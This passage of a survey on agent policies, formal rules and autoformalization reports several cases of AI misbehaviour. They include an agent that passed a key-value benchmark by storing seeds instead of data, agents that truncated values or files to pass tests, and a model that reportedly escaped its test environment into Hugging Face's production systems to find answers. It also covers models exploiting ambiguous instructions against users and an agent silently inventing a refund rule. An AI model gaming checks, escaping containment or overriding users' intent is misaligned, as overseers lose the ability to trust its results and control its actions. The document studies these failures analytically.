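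Benchmarks differ on what counts as common sense. One requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the implied rules of benchmarks that stated none, but often found contradictions. In a test of sales software, the agent had to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a potential customer qualified in light of "recent discussions". In another task it had to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both required responses.

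Benchmarks reflect what researchers find interesting, so these percentages may not apply to companies' own policies. All five benchmarks with general, checkable rules were for agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. A short list of tools and tasks makes it much easier to write down what the agent must not do, but 20 of the 25 benchmarks for such narrow agents had no general, checkable rules.

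### Which written rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues then asked how many stated requirements ordinary software could enforce without relying on a language model's judgment. They examined the airline policy in τ²-Bench, the policy for a car's voice assistant in CAR-bench, and a policy for a medical records assistant in MedAgentBench. After removing sentences that only gave background or that no agent could act on, they judged 93 of 126 requirements (74%) enforceable.

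The number of enforceable rules was 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Language models had written the medical policy because the original benchmark had none. Without the medical policy, 86% of the rules would be enforceable. Most enforceable rules needed only a simple check before a tool call, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Only five of the 93 required keeping track of information or the order of events.

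The other 33 requirements were mainly of four kinds:

- Rules about manner, such as a medical assistant's duty to remain neutral. Software has no simple test for tone.
- Rules against making things up. A check would have to establish whether each statement has support in what the user or the tools provided.
- Rules about procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Developers could enforce this one by splitting the job between two agents, but that means redesigning the system.
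- Rules that need common sense to apply. The airline's agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could make the compensation rule enforceable by blocking payment until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check this condition perfectly, but it serves the rule's purpose less well, because a customer who writes "I want something for the night I spent at the airport" would get nothing.

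In their last experiment, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without software checks for the enforceable rules. All the agents had the full policy in their prompts.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
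| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, hostile users | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks in place, there were no violations in any of the tests, but this was guaranteed because the same checks that counted violations in one condition blocked them in the other. CAR-bench's own measure of whether the agent followed the policy, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 83% to 97%. Success rates never fell. The gains for the car and medical assistants are too large to put down to chance, though the airline assistant's gains could be due to chance. Like the tests of FORGE, these results suggest that agents often recover when software blocks a mistake and explains why.

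The 74% is a share of the written requirements. It does not measure how much of the operators' intent can be enforced by software, because nobody has counted the unwritten requirements.

### The key-value store that stopped storing values

Liu and colleagues' Jitskit project also produced the best-known recent example of an agent exploiting a gap in its requirements. Jitskit's agents repeatedly designed, speed-tested and revised a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one version handled roughly six times as many operations per second as before and passed every correctness test.

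A human reviewer found the gain surprising and read the code. The part that should have looked up stored values contained a random-number generator. The agent had noticed that the benchmark used synthetic data, computing each value from the key and a small starting number, or seed. The agent's database kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test requested it. The answers were correct, and everything fitted in fast memory because the database no longer held any values, but it would have been useless with a customer's actual data.

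Krentsel and colleagues see both of the gaps they describe in this case. Nobody had written that the store must preserve whatever data its users supply, and the test data were predictable in a way real data are not. They admit that they had not thought to state this requirement themselves.

There is a stronger case that the model of the world was bad than that a requirement was missing. The basic rule for such stores is that a read returns the last value written. If the rule covers all possible values, it already forbids the shortcut, because a 16-byte seed can distinguish at most 2¹²⁸ values, while there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes, the size used in many of the researchers' tests. An attempt to prove the rule for arbitrary data would therefore have failed, but a proof that assumed the benchmark's data would have succeeded and certified a useless database.

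Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the test values and checking that data survive a restart. They also gave Jitskit an auditor agent that periodically looks for such tricks and writes new tests to catch them.

In another of their examples, the code alone is not enough to tell whether a design is a trick or a legitimate optimisation. On one set of recorded requests, the agent used each key directly as a position in memory, which was very fast because the keys happened to be consecutive whole numbers. With most other keys, the database would have silently returned wrong answers. The design is legitimate if a customer really does have consecutive keys and this is in the specification.

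### Why an optimising agent finds omissions

Krentsel and colleagues use the term reward hacking for cases like the key-value store. An agent trying to improve a score finds behaviour that raises it but that the responsible people would reject, and the evaluator accepts the result because of a gap in the requirements or in the model of the world. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. A robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects may tip the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again.

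A good employee would probably not have delivered that database, because anyone who works with databases knows that they are meant to store data and that losing some would anger colleagues. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, adds that agents lack much of the business context that experienced employees take for granted. People also exploit badly chosen targets, such as some sales quotas, so the difference between employees and agents is one of degree.

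Speed makes the difference larger. Suppose that one design in a thousand exploits an omission. A developer who tries ten designs has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰) of finding at least one that does, while an agent that tries a thousand has about a 63% chance. If such a design scores higher than every design that doesn't exploit the omission, a process that keeps the highest-scoring design will keep one that does. Real agents don't pick designs at random, and the feedback from each test can lead them to an omission sooner. Longer searches and more detailed feedback also produce real improvements, so developers cannot simply do without them.

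Liu and colleagues saw this repeatedly. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same specifications and number of rounds as Jitskit, but without Jitskit's planner, critic and auditor. On some specifications, Claude Code did well only by cheating, for instance by cutting every value to a fixed length.

Written policies can also omit limits on how an agent may do its task. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's reference solutions. The task rewarded solutions, but no written rule required the model to find them inside the test environment.

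### The airline ticket

Agents also find omissions in policies when they are trying to help someone. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported how the model had handled a case in the benchmark τ²-Bench. A distressed customer wanted to move a basic economy flight by two days. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark's correct response was to refuse. But the policy also lets customers with any ticket, "including basic economy", change to another cabin. The model proposed upgrading the customer to ordinary economy and then changing the flight, which the policy allows in that cabin. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

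Anthropic described the episode differently in two documents. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that finding ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model's system card, a longer technical report, lists the same manoeuvre as a loophole that led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also describes a variant in which the customer moves back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, and another trick in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one.

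The airline would probably accept the upgrade. The rule about cabins mentions basic economy by name, so whoever wrote it had those tickets in mind. An airline sells inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who need flexibility will pay more, and this customer would pay the difference in fare. The airline would also keep a grateful passenger. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* regards the model's behaviour as aligned, provided that nobody has told it to follow the spirit of the rules.

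The opposite reading is also plausible. The cabin rule lets customers change cabin "without changing the flights", which suggests that it was not meant as a step towards a new flight. The restriction also works only if customers have to decide in advance whether to buy flexibility. If they can buy it on the day they need it, few will pay for it when they book, just as few people would insure their homes if they could do so after a fire. And if the customer can return to basic economy and recover the difference, avoiding the ban costs almost nothing.

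The airline is fictional, so nobody can ask what it intended. Upgrading alone seems acceptable, but upgrading and then returning to basic economy does not, because only the first leaves the airline with the higher fare. A real airline might well have had no view until an agent tried this, in which case there was no settled intention for the policy to capture.

Translating the policy into logic would force a decision. A monitor could apply either of these rules:

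- deny a flight change if the ticket is in basic economy now;
- deny a flight change if the customer originally bought the ticket in basic economy.

The upgrade gets past the first rule but not the second. Both are reasonable translations of "basic economy flights cannot be modified", and a programmer might choose the first simply because the database already records the current cabin.

Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent every path to a modification. The model therefore seems to have followed the airline's intention once the policy stated it. After Anthropic corrected this and other faults in the airline test, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Anthropic advises against using the original version to compare models.

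### Whether capable models supply the missing common sense

One objection to this whole argument is that human employees also work with incomplete instructions, and companies manage because people fill in the gaps. If a language model understands what the shop owner would want, the written policy can be short and leave the rest to the model's judgment.

Results from *EnigmaForge* (2026) support this. In this benchmark, models have to work out the facts of a story and take the action that the situation calls for. When the models were not told what the problem was, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.1% of tasks and GPT-6 Sol in 75.0%. Telling Astra the question did not improve its performance.

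But other leading models did far worse. Claude Opus 5.5 was second-best at recovering the facts, yet it succeeded in only 22.0% of tasks when the problem was unstated, and three models succeeded in less than 5%. Knowing the relevant facts is evidently a different skill from noticing that they call for action, so an operator cannot assume that a strong model has both.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested more directly whether agents meet unstated expectations, using simulated tasks based on iPhone functions. A user might ask the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and expect it to spare active projects and files without a backup. The agent could discover each hidden requirement by exploring the simulated environment. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios, though newer models may do better. That figure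 probably understates how well models do in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. They also required that at least one had passed, to exclude impossible scenarios.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 solutions by leading models that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. It used language models to write more tests from each task's description, and kept only the tests that the benchmark's reference solution passed. By this standard, 1,545 of the solutions (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task. In one case, an agent had to make a compressed file smaller than another. It cut off the end of the file, which made the file unreadable, but the solution passed because the official test checked only the length.

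When a task's description left it unclear whether a feature was necessary, Yao and colleagues blamed the description rather than the solution. Many of the violations are therefore breaches of stated requirements that the tests failed to catch, which Krentsel and colleagues would call an evaluation gap. This makes the percentage weaker evidence about common sense than it appears, although truncating the file did show a lack of common sense.

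A model that understands what a user means may still not act on it, and may use that understanding to evade the instruction. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. The stronger models recognised the ambiguity and used it to pursue the goal they had been given at the user's expense. Models that exploited the loopholes reasoned explicitly about the conflict.

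A model can also supply common sense that the operator doesn't share. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. Under this rule, which may look sensible, a customer who returned two identical lamps would receive only one refund. Krentsel and colleagues expect better models to resolve common, well-documented omissions by themselves, but not those that involve rare conditions or facts specific to one organisation. For example, a model may be able to delete a file but unable to determine whether the company wants it to stay deleted after someone restores a backup.

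The shop can still benefit from a model's judgment. A formal rule can cap what the agent pays, while the model decides which claims below the cap deserve payment. The proof covers only the cap, so the quality of those decisions depends on the model.

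## How policies are translated into logic, and how the translation is checked

An operator can have an engineer translate a written policy into Cedar or Datalog, or ask a language model to do it. Autoformalization is the machine translation of natural language into a formal language, and it makes formal policies much less work to produce. It also adds a source of error, because the formal rules may differ from the written policy as well as from what the operator wanted.

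### Translating a refund policy

Suppose the shop's policy reads: "Customers may return goods within 30 days. Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, unless the goods are defective." The translation has five steps:

1. Split the text into clauses. This policy contains a time limit, an approval requirement and an exception. The translator has to decide whether the exception covers only the approval or also lets customers return defective goods after 30 days.
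2. Choose predicates. "Defective" could mean that the customer reported a fault or that a member of staff confirmed one.
3. Generate the rules. The second sentence becomes: for every refund r, if amount(r) > 500 and not defective(r), then approved(r).
4. Check the syntax. Software rejects missing brackets, unknown predicates and comparisons between a number and a piece of text.
5. Check the meaning. A person or a model compares the rules with the text and sends back any that do not match.

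The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* follows this pattern. It first uses the agent's tool definitions to build a schema, which lists the tools and their arguments, so that a rule about a nonexistent tool fails at once. A language model then writes Cedar rules. Ordinary software checks them for syntax errors, conflicts and rules that can never have an effect, and a second model judges whether they match the policy's meaning. The first model revises the rules in response to both checks.

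For the last step, Palumbo and colleagues check FORGE's translations for coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule, and faithfulness, meaning that the text justifies every formal rule. A coverage check should detect if the translator drops the 30-day limit, and a faithfulness check should detect if it adds an unsupported rule against refunding gift cards. A check may also fail because the written policy is ambiguous, in which case somebody has to rewrite the policy.

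Both checks depend on how closely the reviewer compares the content of the rules with the policy. FORGE's airline rule accepts a customer's confirmation of one change as confirmation of the next. It has a clear source in the written policy, and that part of the policy has a rule, so a reviewer who only matched rules to sentences would find nothing wrong.

### Why a compiler accepts a wrong rule

Suppose the translator gets the exception backwards and writes: if amount(r) > 500 and defective(r), then approved(r). Now a manager has to approve large refunds for defective goods but not for anything else. The compiler accepts the rule because it is well formed, since both predicates exist and 500 is a number. The software treats "defective" only as a name for something true or false, and would process the rule the same way if the name were "blue".

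Mistakes about units also go undetected. If the payment system records amounts in cents, "amount above 500" means any refund above $5. A proof checker cannot catch this mistake, because it takes the rule as given.

The medical policy in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* lets an agent mark an order as urgent only if the user asked for that. According to the comments in the final rules, an earlier working rule contradicted this policy by blocking urgent orders even when the user had asked for them.

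High acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that specifications have the intended meaning. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four systems built on GPT-5.6 translate 189 programming tasks into Lean specifications. Depending on the system, Lean accepted a specification as well formed for 85% to 96% of the tasks. They warn that an agent can cheat an evaluation that relies on this check, because a well-formed specification can still state the wrong relation between inputs and outputs.

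### A medical policy in Cedar

The main test of autoformalization for agents used the same medical policy. Hong and colleagues had written software checks by hand for 23 of its 88 rules, and the automatic translation covered more. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of medical-records agents and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked.

The Cedar rules blocked nearly every run in which an agent tried to write to a patient's record. They blocked 253 of 259 such runs (98%) on ordinary tasks and all 99 on tasks designed to provoke violations. Even when agents ran under the 23 handwritten checks, and so violated none of them, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of 86 runs with a write on ordinary tasks.

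The researchers present the higher block rate as evidence of broader coverage. It is some evidence, because the additional rules do apply to what agents do. But a single rule that denied every write would have scored 100%. Telling a thorough translation from an overly strict one also requires judging whether each blocked action broke the policy.

The result also doesn't show that the rules are unusable. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing anything. If few of the recorded runs contained a confirmation, these rules alone could account for most of the blocks. A live agent could respond to a denial by asking the user, but the actions in a recorded run are fixed. Testing whether the rules are usable would require running live agents under them and counting completed tasks, as the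 tests of FORGE did. The researchers note that developers who find a policy too restrictive tend to switch the protection off.

Some of the blocks also come from additional restrictions that the written policy did not contain. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 copy these restrictions from the earlier study's program code to make the comparison with the handwritten checks fair.

The rules also show how much the choice of predicates can change a policy's meaning. The policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The researchers translated this into Cedar as a ban on requesting more than 50 results at a time. They chose that threshold because legitimate requests in their data were usually for 10 or fewer. The rule therefore blocks a doctor who needs 51 laboratory values but allows an agent to fetch 50 irrelevant ones.

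Another rule requires the user to confirm a review of the patient's allergies before the agent orders medication. Its predicate, "user_confirmed_allergy_check", becomes true when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". A message such as "I haven't checked her allergies" might also match. The Cedar rule looks faithful to the policy because of the predicate's name and because the pattern is in a different program.

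### Programs verified against almost nothing

Translation errors are easier to measure in programming than in business policy, because researchers can run the resulting program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studies programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each program meets its specification. The most important part of such a specification is usually the postcondition, which states what must be true of the result.

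They rebuilt another team's system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, only 5.3% had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. For accepted programs without a postcondition, the verifier had established properties such as termination, but no general fact about the results. The pattern was similar on two harder benchmarks, where about 10% of accepted programs had a postcondition.

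Most of the programs were correct, and 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests. The proofs added very little evidence of the programs' correctness, probably because the example in the original team's prompt has no postcondition either.

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, there is a correct definition of the maximum, but the program's postcondition never refers to it, so the verifier doesn't check the program against it. In another, the postcondition does refer to the definition, but the definition accepts any result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. If lists can contain negative numbers, this definition also rejects −3, the correct answer for [−5, −3].

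The researchers' own system, VCG, prevents the first mistake by rejecting any program whose postconditions never mention a definition from the specification, but this was not enough to prevent the second. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and on another 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the second benchmark's tests, only 535 (41%) also passed further checks that included their preconditions (which inputs the program has to handle) and postconditions, so many programs were right even though their specifications were inadequate.

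The 1.9% figure is a poor estimate of how many specifications were useful. A postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, and it is worthless if the definition it refers to is always true. A hidden test can also fail because of a fault in the conversion to the final programming language or in the test. All the results come from one model. The 5.3% figure is harder to dismiss, because a program with no postcondition has no stated result to prove.

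### Specifications that copy a program's mistakes

A good specification should expose a wrong program by making its proof fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models wrote a specification from each program and its problem, without being told whether the program was correct.

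For all three models, only 24% to 26% of the wrong programs received a specification that matched the problem and exposed the error. Many of the other specifications had syntax errors, stated the wrong requirement or were too complicated to classify.

Outright false assurance, where the verifier accepted a wrong program, was less common and occurred in 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%). In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak to catch the error. In the other 111, the program had led the model to write the error into the specification. An operator who has a model infer a refund policy from last year's payments runs the same risk. If staff routinely and improperly split large refunds, the inferred policy will permit it.

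Even when the program is correct, a successful proof can establish very little. In one problem, a figure starts as a single square and grows at each stage by adding every neighbouring square, so it has 1, 5 and then 13 squares. The program calculates the number for stage n as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal the same formula, and the verifier proved it immediately. When it was also given the problem, it defined the figure by its growth, which is closer to what the problem asks, but the verifier could not complete the proof. Across the correct programs, 23% of specifications written from the code alone passed, compared with 18% of those written from both the code and the problem. Ranking the two methods by completed proofs would therefore favour the code-only method, although its specifications are less informative.

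Verifier feedback is also ambiguous, because a proof can fail when either the specification or the program is wrong. When the models first worked from the problem alone and then repeatedly revised their specifications, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose only from 25% to 29%.

These percentages probably understate what current models can do, since the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. The labels are also approximate, because Wang and colleagues assigned them by running up to 40 test cases per specification, and the results agreed only moderately with human analysis.

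### Checking for vacuous rules

A specification is vacuous if it is satisfied without constraining the behaviour that matters. Hardware engineers met this problem long before language models wrote specifications. A typical requirement for a chip is that every request eventually receives an answer. If a design mistake prevents requests from ever being sent, the requirement holds because there is nothing to answer. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM in Haifa reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new design. Such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings.

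Software can check whether a policy rule blocks any possible action that would be allowed without it. If no such action exists, the rule has no effect. Suppose the shop's rule applies when the currency is "USD" and the amount is above 500, but the payment system writes "usd" in lower case. If the schema lists the permitted values, the check will report that the rule can never apply.

This check doesn't require knowing what the owner wants, so it can run automatically on every rule. But it finds only rules that have no effect. The definition of the maximum as any number of zero or more passes because it rules out −1. The shop's original rule also passes because it blocks an unapproved refund of $600, even though two refunds of $400 get around it.

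### Testing a specification with good and bad outputs

A more demanding approach is to test the specification on particular cases. It should accept outputs that are known to be right and reject outputs that are known to be wrong. Lahiri describes a way to do this before anyone has written the program. Each test consists of an input i and its correct output o. The specification S should satisfy two conditions:

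- S(i, o) is true for every test;
- S(i, o′) is false when a changed output o′ replaces o.

The share of changed outputs that S rejects measures how discriminating S is. For the list [5, 3, 7], the correct maximum is 7, and four changed outputs might be −1, 0, 3 and 8. The weak definition accepts 7, as it should, but rejects only −1, so its score is one in four. This kind of check revealed that an empty list could satisfy the specification for common elements.

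The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs are chosen. If all of them were negative, the weak definition would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore often use mutation, making small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and collecting the wrong answers that result. These resemble programmers' mistakes, but they are still only a sample. Mutation can also reveal gaps in the tests. If an engineer changes the shop's limit from $500 to $5,000 and every test case still gives the expected result, the tests have not checked the limit.

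Tests of outputs can miss a fault in a specification's precondition. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one. Its precondition, however, accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle, so the specification never applied and any program would satisfy it. They recommend separately measuring how many of the required inputs a specification accepts.

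Testing a specification written in a rich logical language may require a proof, even for a single test. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had models write specifications for the HumanEval tasks in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct outputs and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the tasks.

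Yang and colleagues also had models attempt the acceptance proofs for 164 specifications that experts had written and cross-checked. The best model completed all the proofs for only 50 of them (30%), so much of the models' apparent weakness in writing specifications may be weakness in proving things about them. For this reason, the researchers treat a failed proof as inconclusive. The newest of the six models they tested date from late 2025, and models have probably improved at both skills since.

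An operator can test a policy the same way, with a list of actions the agent should and shouldn't be able to take. Two refunds of $400 on one claim would expose the loophole in the shop's rule, if somebody thought to include them.

### Translating the rule back into English

Another check is to have a model translate the formal rule back into plain language so that a reader can compare it with the original. The model must not see the original text, or it may repeat the intended rule instead of translating the formal one. The rule with the reversed exception would be translated as "refunds above $500 for defective goods need approval", which the owner would probably recognise as wrong.

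Back-translation works well for catching reversed conditions, missing exceptions and wrong numbers, but less well for errors hidden in a predicate. For example, "the user confirmed the allergy check" is a fair description of the medical rule, but it omits the pattern of words the predicate relies on. A back-translation can also be as vague as the original. If "within 30 days" comes back unchanged, the reader can't tell whether the rule counts from the order or the delivery.

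A fully automatic version translates the rule into English and then back into logic, and keeps the rule if the two formulas are equivalent. This no longer needs a human reader, but it also doesn't compare the rule with the original policy, so a wrong rule that is easy to describe will pass the check.

### Comparing independent translations

Instead of checking one translation, an operator can ask for several and see whether they agree. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, can tell when two differently worded rules always give the same answer. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, generate ten translations of each text and sort them into groups with the same meaning. They measure disagreement by entropy:

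H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. If every translation counts equally, groups of nine and one give H = 0.33 (using natural logarithms), while groups of four, three and three give H = 1.09.

When entropy is low, Hou and colleagues take a translation from the largest group. When it is moderate, a language model chooses between the two largest groups, because the correct translation is often in the second. When it is high, they combine the two leading translations or discard the example. They trained a smaller model on the selected translations. On a test of logical reasoning, at least one of that model's ten attempts was correct for 55% of the items, compared with 50% after training without this selection.

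Several of these researchers work at Amazon, which sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares chatbots' answers with rules extracted from a company's documents. Amazon has advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the service. That figure is a maximum rather than an average, and it measures how well the service judges answers against the rules, not whether the rules express what the company wants.

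Agreement is weaker evidence when the translations come from the same model, because they may share a mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that must return the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such number. Eight of one model's 30 translations made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a number exists. Only five were correct, so voting selected the mistaken version.

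To address this, they construct two languages for each task and make the model express the requirement in both. Both languages can express the correct specification, but they divide it into different building blocks, so the model cannot write one version and get the other by swapping words. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that a version in one language is equivalent to a version in the other.

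Dai and colleagues compared this method with voting and with the automatic round trip on two programming benchmarks. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted all the correct outputs they tried and caught every faulty program. The table gives averages over three model settings.

| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct (HumanEval+) | Accepted specifications that were correct (LiveCodeBench) | Tasks with an accepted specification (HumanEval+) | Tasks with an accepted specification (LiveCodeBench) |
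|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 32% | 19% | not reported | not reported |
| Round trip through English | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Largest group wins | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Agreement between two languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

All three checks helped, but even with the best one, about 40% of the accepted specifications were wrong. That check was more accurate partly because it accepted far fewer specifications. Accepting so few was justified, because the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting and the round trip accepted a specification for many more tasks than that, so they must often have accepted a wrong one.

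Using two languages reduced shared mistakes but did not eliminate them. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they were written in the same language and 22% of the time if they were written in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10% to 6%.

Disagreement between specifications can be useful because it can reveal questions that a task description leaves open. In one task, a program must check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The description doesn't say what to do if the first word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" in that case, while in the other all ten required "true". Specifications in the same language mostly agreed, so only comparing the two languages revealed the gap, which somebody then has to resolve.

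### Whether any check can do without a person

Lahiri argues that this is the central difficulty. He distinguishes autoformalization, which assumes a complete text and aims to translate all of it accurately, from what he calls intent formalization, which starts from an incomplete request and tries to produce checkable statements of what the user wants. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops any number that appeared twice. An accurate translation cannot settle which one the user wants, because the text supports both readings.

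Lahiri thinks a few well-chosen tests may be enough for a small program, while critical software may justify a full formal specification and proof. Even partial specifications can help. In one study he describes, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects.

Users have limited time, so Lahiri wants software to show them the cases most likely to reveal a misunderstanding. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to choose the right output. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

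He concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. The other checks seem to support this. Tests need correct outputs, which come from a person or from a program that somebody already trusts. Back-translation needs a reader or a comparison with the original text. Agreement between translations shows how models tend to read a text, which is often, but not always, what its author meant. Checks for vacuous or contradictory rules need no outside authority, but they can only show that a specification is bad.

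Even a perfect translation of a text may not capture what its writer meant. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved a formal statement of problem 124 on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The problem is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of certain whole numbers. Aristotle proved a version that counts 1 as a power of each of them, which is much easier than the version Erdős and three co-authors published in 1996, where 1 does not count. Erdős had stated the easier version himself in later papers, possibly by mistake. The formal statement matched his words and the proof was valid, so comparing the statement with the text would not have revealed a problem. Mathematicians who knew the 1996 paper recognized that it posed a different, harder question.

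But people can misjudge formal rules. When Lahiri and colleagues ran automated tests on a set of specifications that experts had labelled, they found three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors that the experts had missed. People are often better at judging a concrete case than a formula, and software can find such cases for them. The shop's owner might approve the original refund rule after reading it, but object when she sees two unapproved refunds of $400 for the same appliance.

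She will see that case only if something brings it to her attention. A system like TiCoder shows the user cases on which its candidates disagree. If every candidate treats each refund separately, as the wording of the policy suggests, they will all permit the two payments, and the system won't show her the case.

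## When the facts or the model of the world behind a proof are wrong

If the data a formal rule relies on is wrong, the rule can match a business owner's intention exactly and still permit a refund she would refuse. The rule "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval" works as intended only if refunds are labeled "approved" exactly when a manager has approved them. Likewise, a ban on emailing sensitive files protects only the files labeled "sensitive".

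### A valid proof from a false label

Suppose the shop's software works out approval from two recorded facts:

`Approved(r) :- ApprovedBy(r, p), Manager(p).`

Read aloud, the rule is: refund r is approved if person p approved it and p is a manager. Sam managed the shop until March and now works in the warehouse, but nobody has updated the staff directory. In June the following happens:

1. A customer claims $800 for a washing machine. The agent creates refund 17 and asks for approval.
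2. Sam still receives these requests and clicks "approve" out of habit. The software records ApprovedBy(17, Sam).
3. The monitor finds Manager(Sam) in the directory and derives Approved(17).
4. The amount is above $500 and the approval is there, so the monitor releases the payment.

A proof checker would accept every step, because the permission follows from the rule and the recorded facts. But one of those facts stopped being true in March. This is a model gap, because the proof assumes an up-to-date directory.

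The shop could compare the directory with the payroll every night, which would probably have caught the error. But the payroll is another record that somebody has to keep correct. Mistakes can also spread. If an employee marks the salary list as public in a monitor that passes labels on, such as Tether, the monitor also treats every copy the agent makes as public.

### How often extracted facts are wrong

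Many of the facts a policy needs are in emails and chat messages, which lack the fixed format of a staff directory, so a language model has to extract them. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested a system that separates this extraction from the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a written policy into logic once. For each question, another model, which doesn't see the policy, fills in a form with the relevant facts, and a solver applies the rules to those facts.

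The researchers tested four open-weight models on three sets of mostly objective rules and on one subjective policy, which required the models to classify workplace situations as safe or unsafe. The table gives the range of exactly correct answers across the models.

| Task | Model alone, with the policy in its prompt | Model extracts facts, solver applies rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
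| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

In the airline results, all four models used the same rules and solver, but accuracy depended heavily on the facts each model extracted. Accuracy rounded to 100% with facts from GPT-OSS-120B, so the rules and solver must have been right for practically every question. It was 61% with facts from Granite-4.1 8B, a much smaller model. Nearly all of Granite's errors must therefore have come from wrong facts, which led the solver to the wrong fee even though it reasoned correctly.

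The tax results suggest a different fault. All four models scored 31%, although they differ greatly in ability. Extraction errors would probably have varied between models, as they did for baggage, so the more likely cause is something the models shared, such as the translated rules or the form. The researchers acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps.

They also reworded each question in six ways, for example by adding distracting details or an angry tone. GPT-OSS's accuracy on baggage fees fell from 38% to 27% without the solver, but only from 100% to 98% with it. These gains may overstate how much the method helps, because unaided answers about baggage averaged 63 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which leaves little room to work out a fee step by step.

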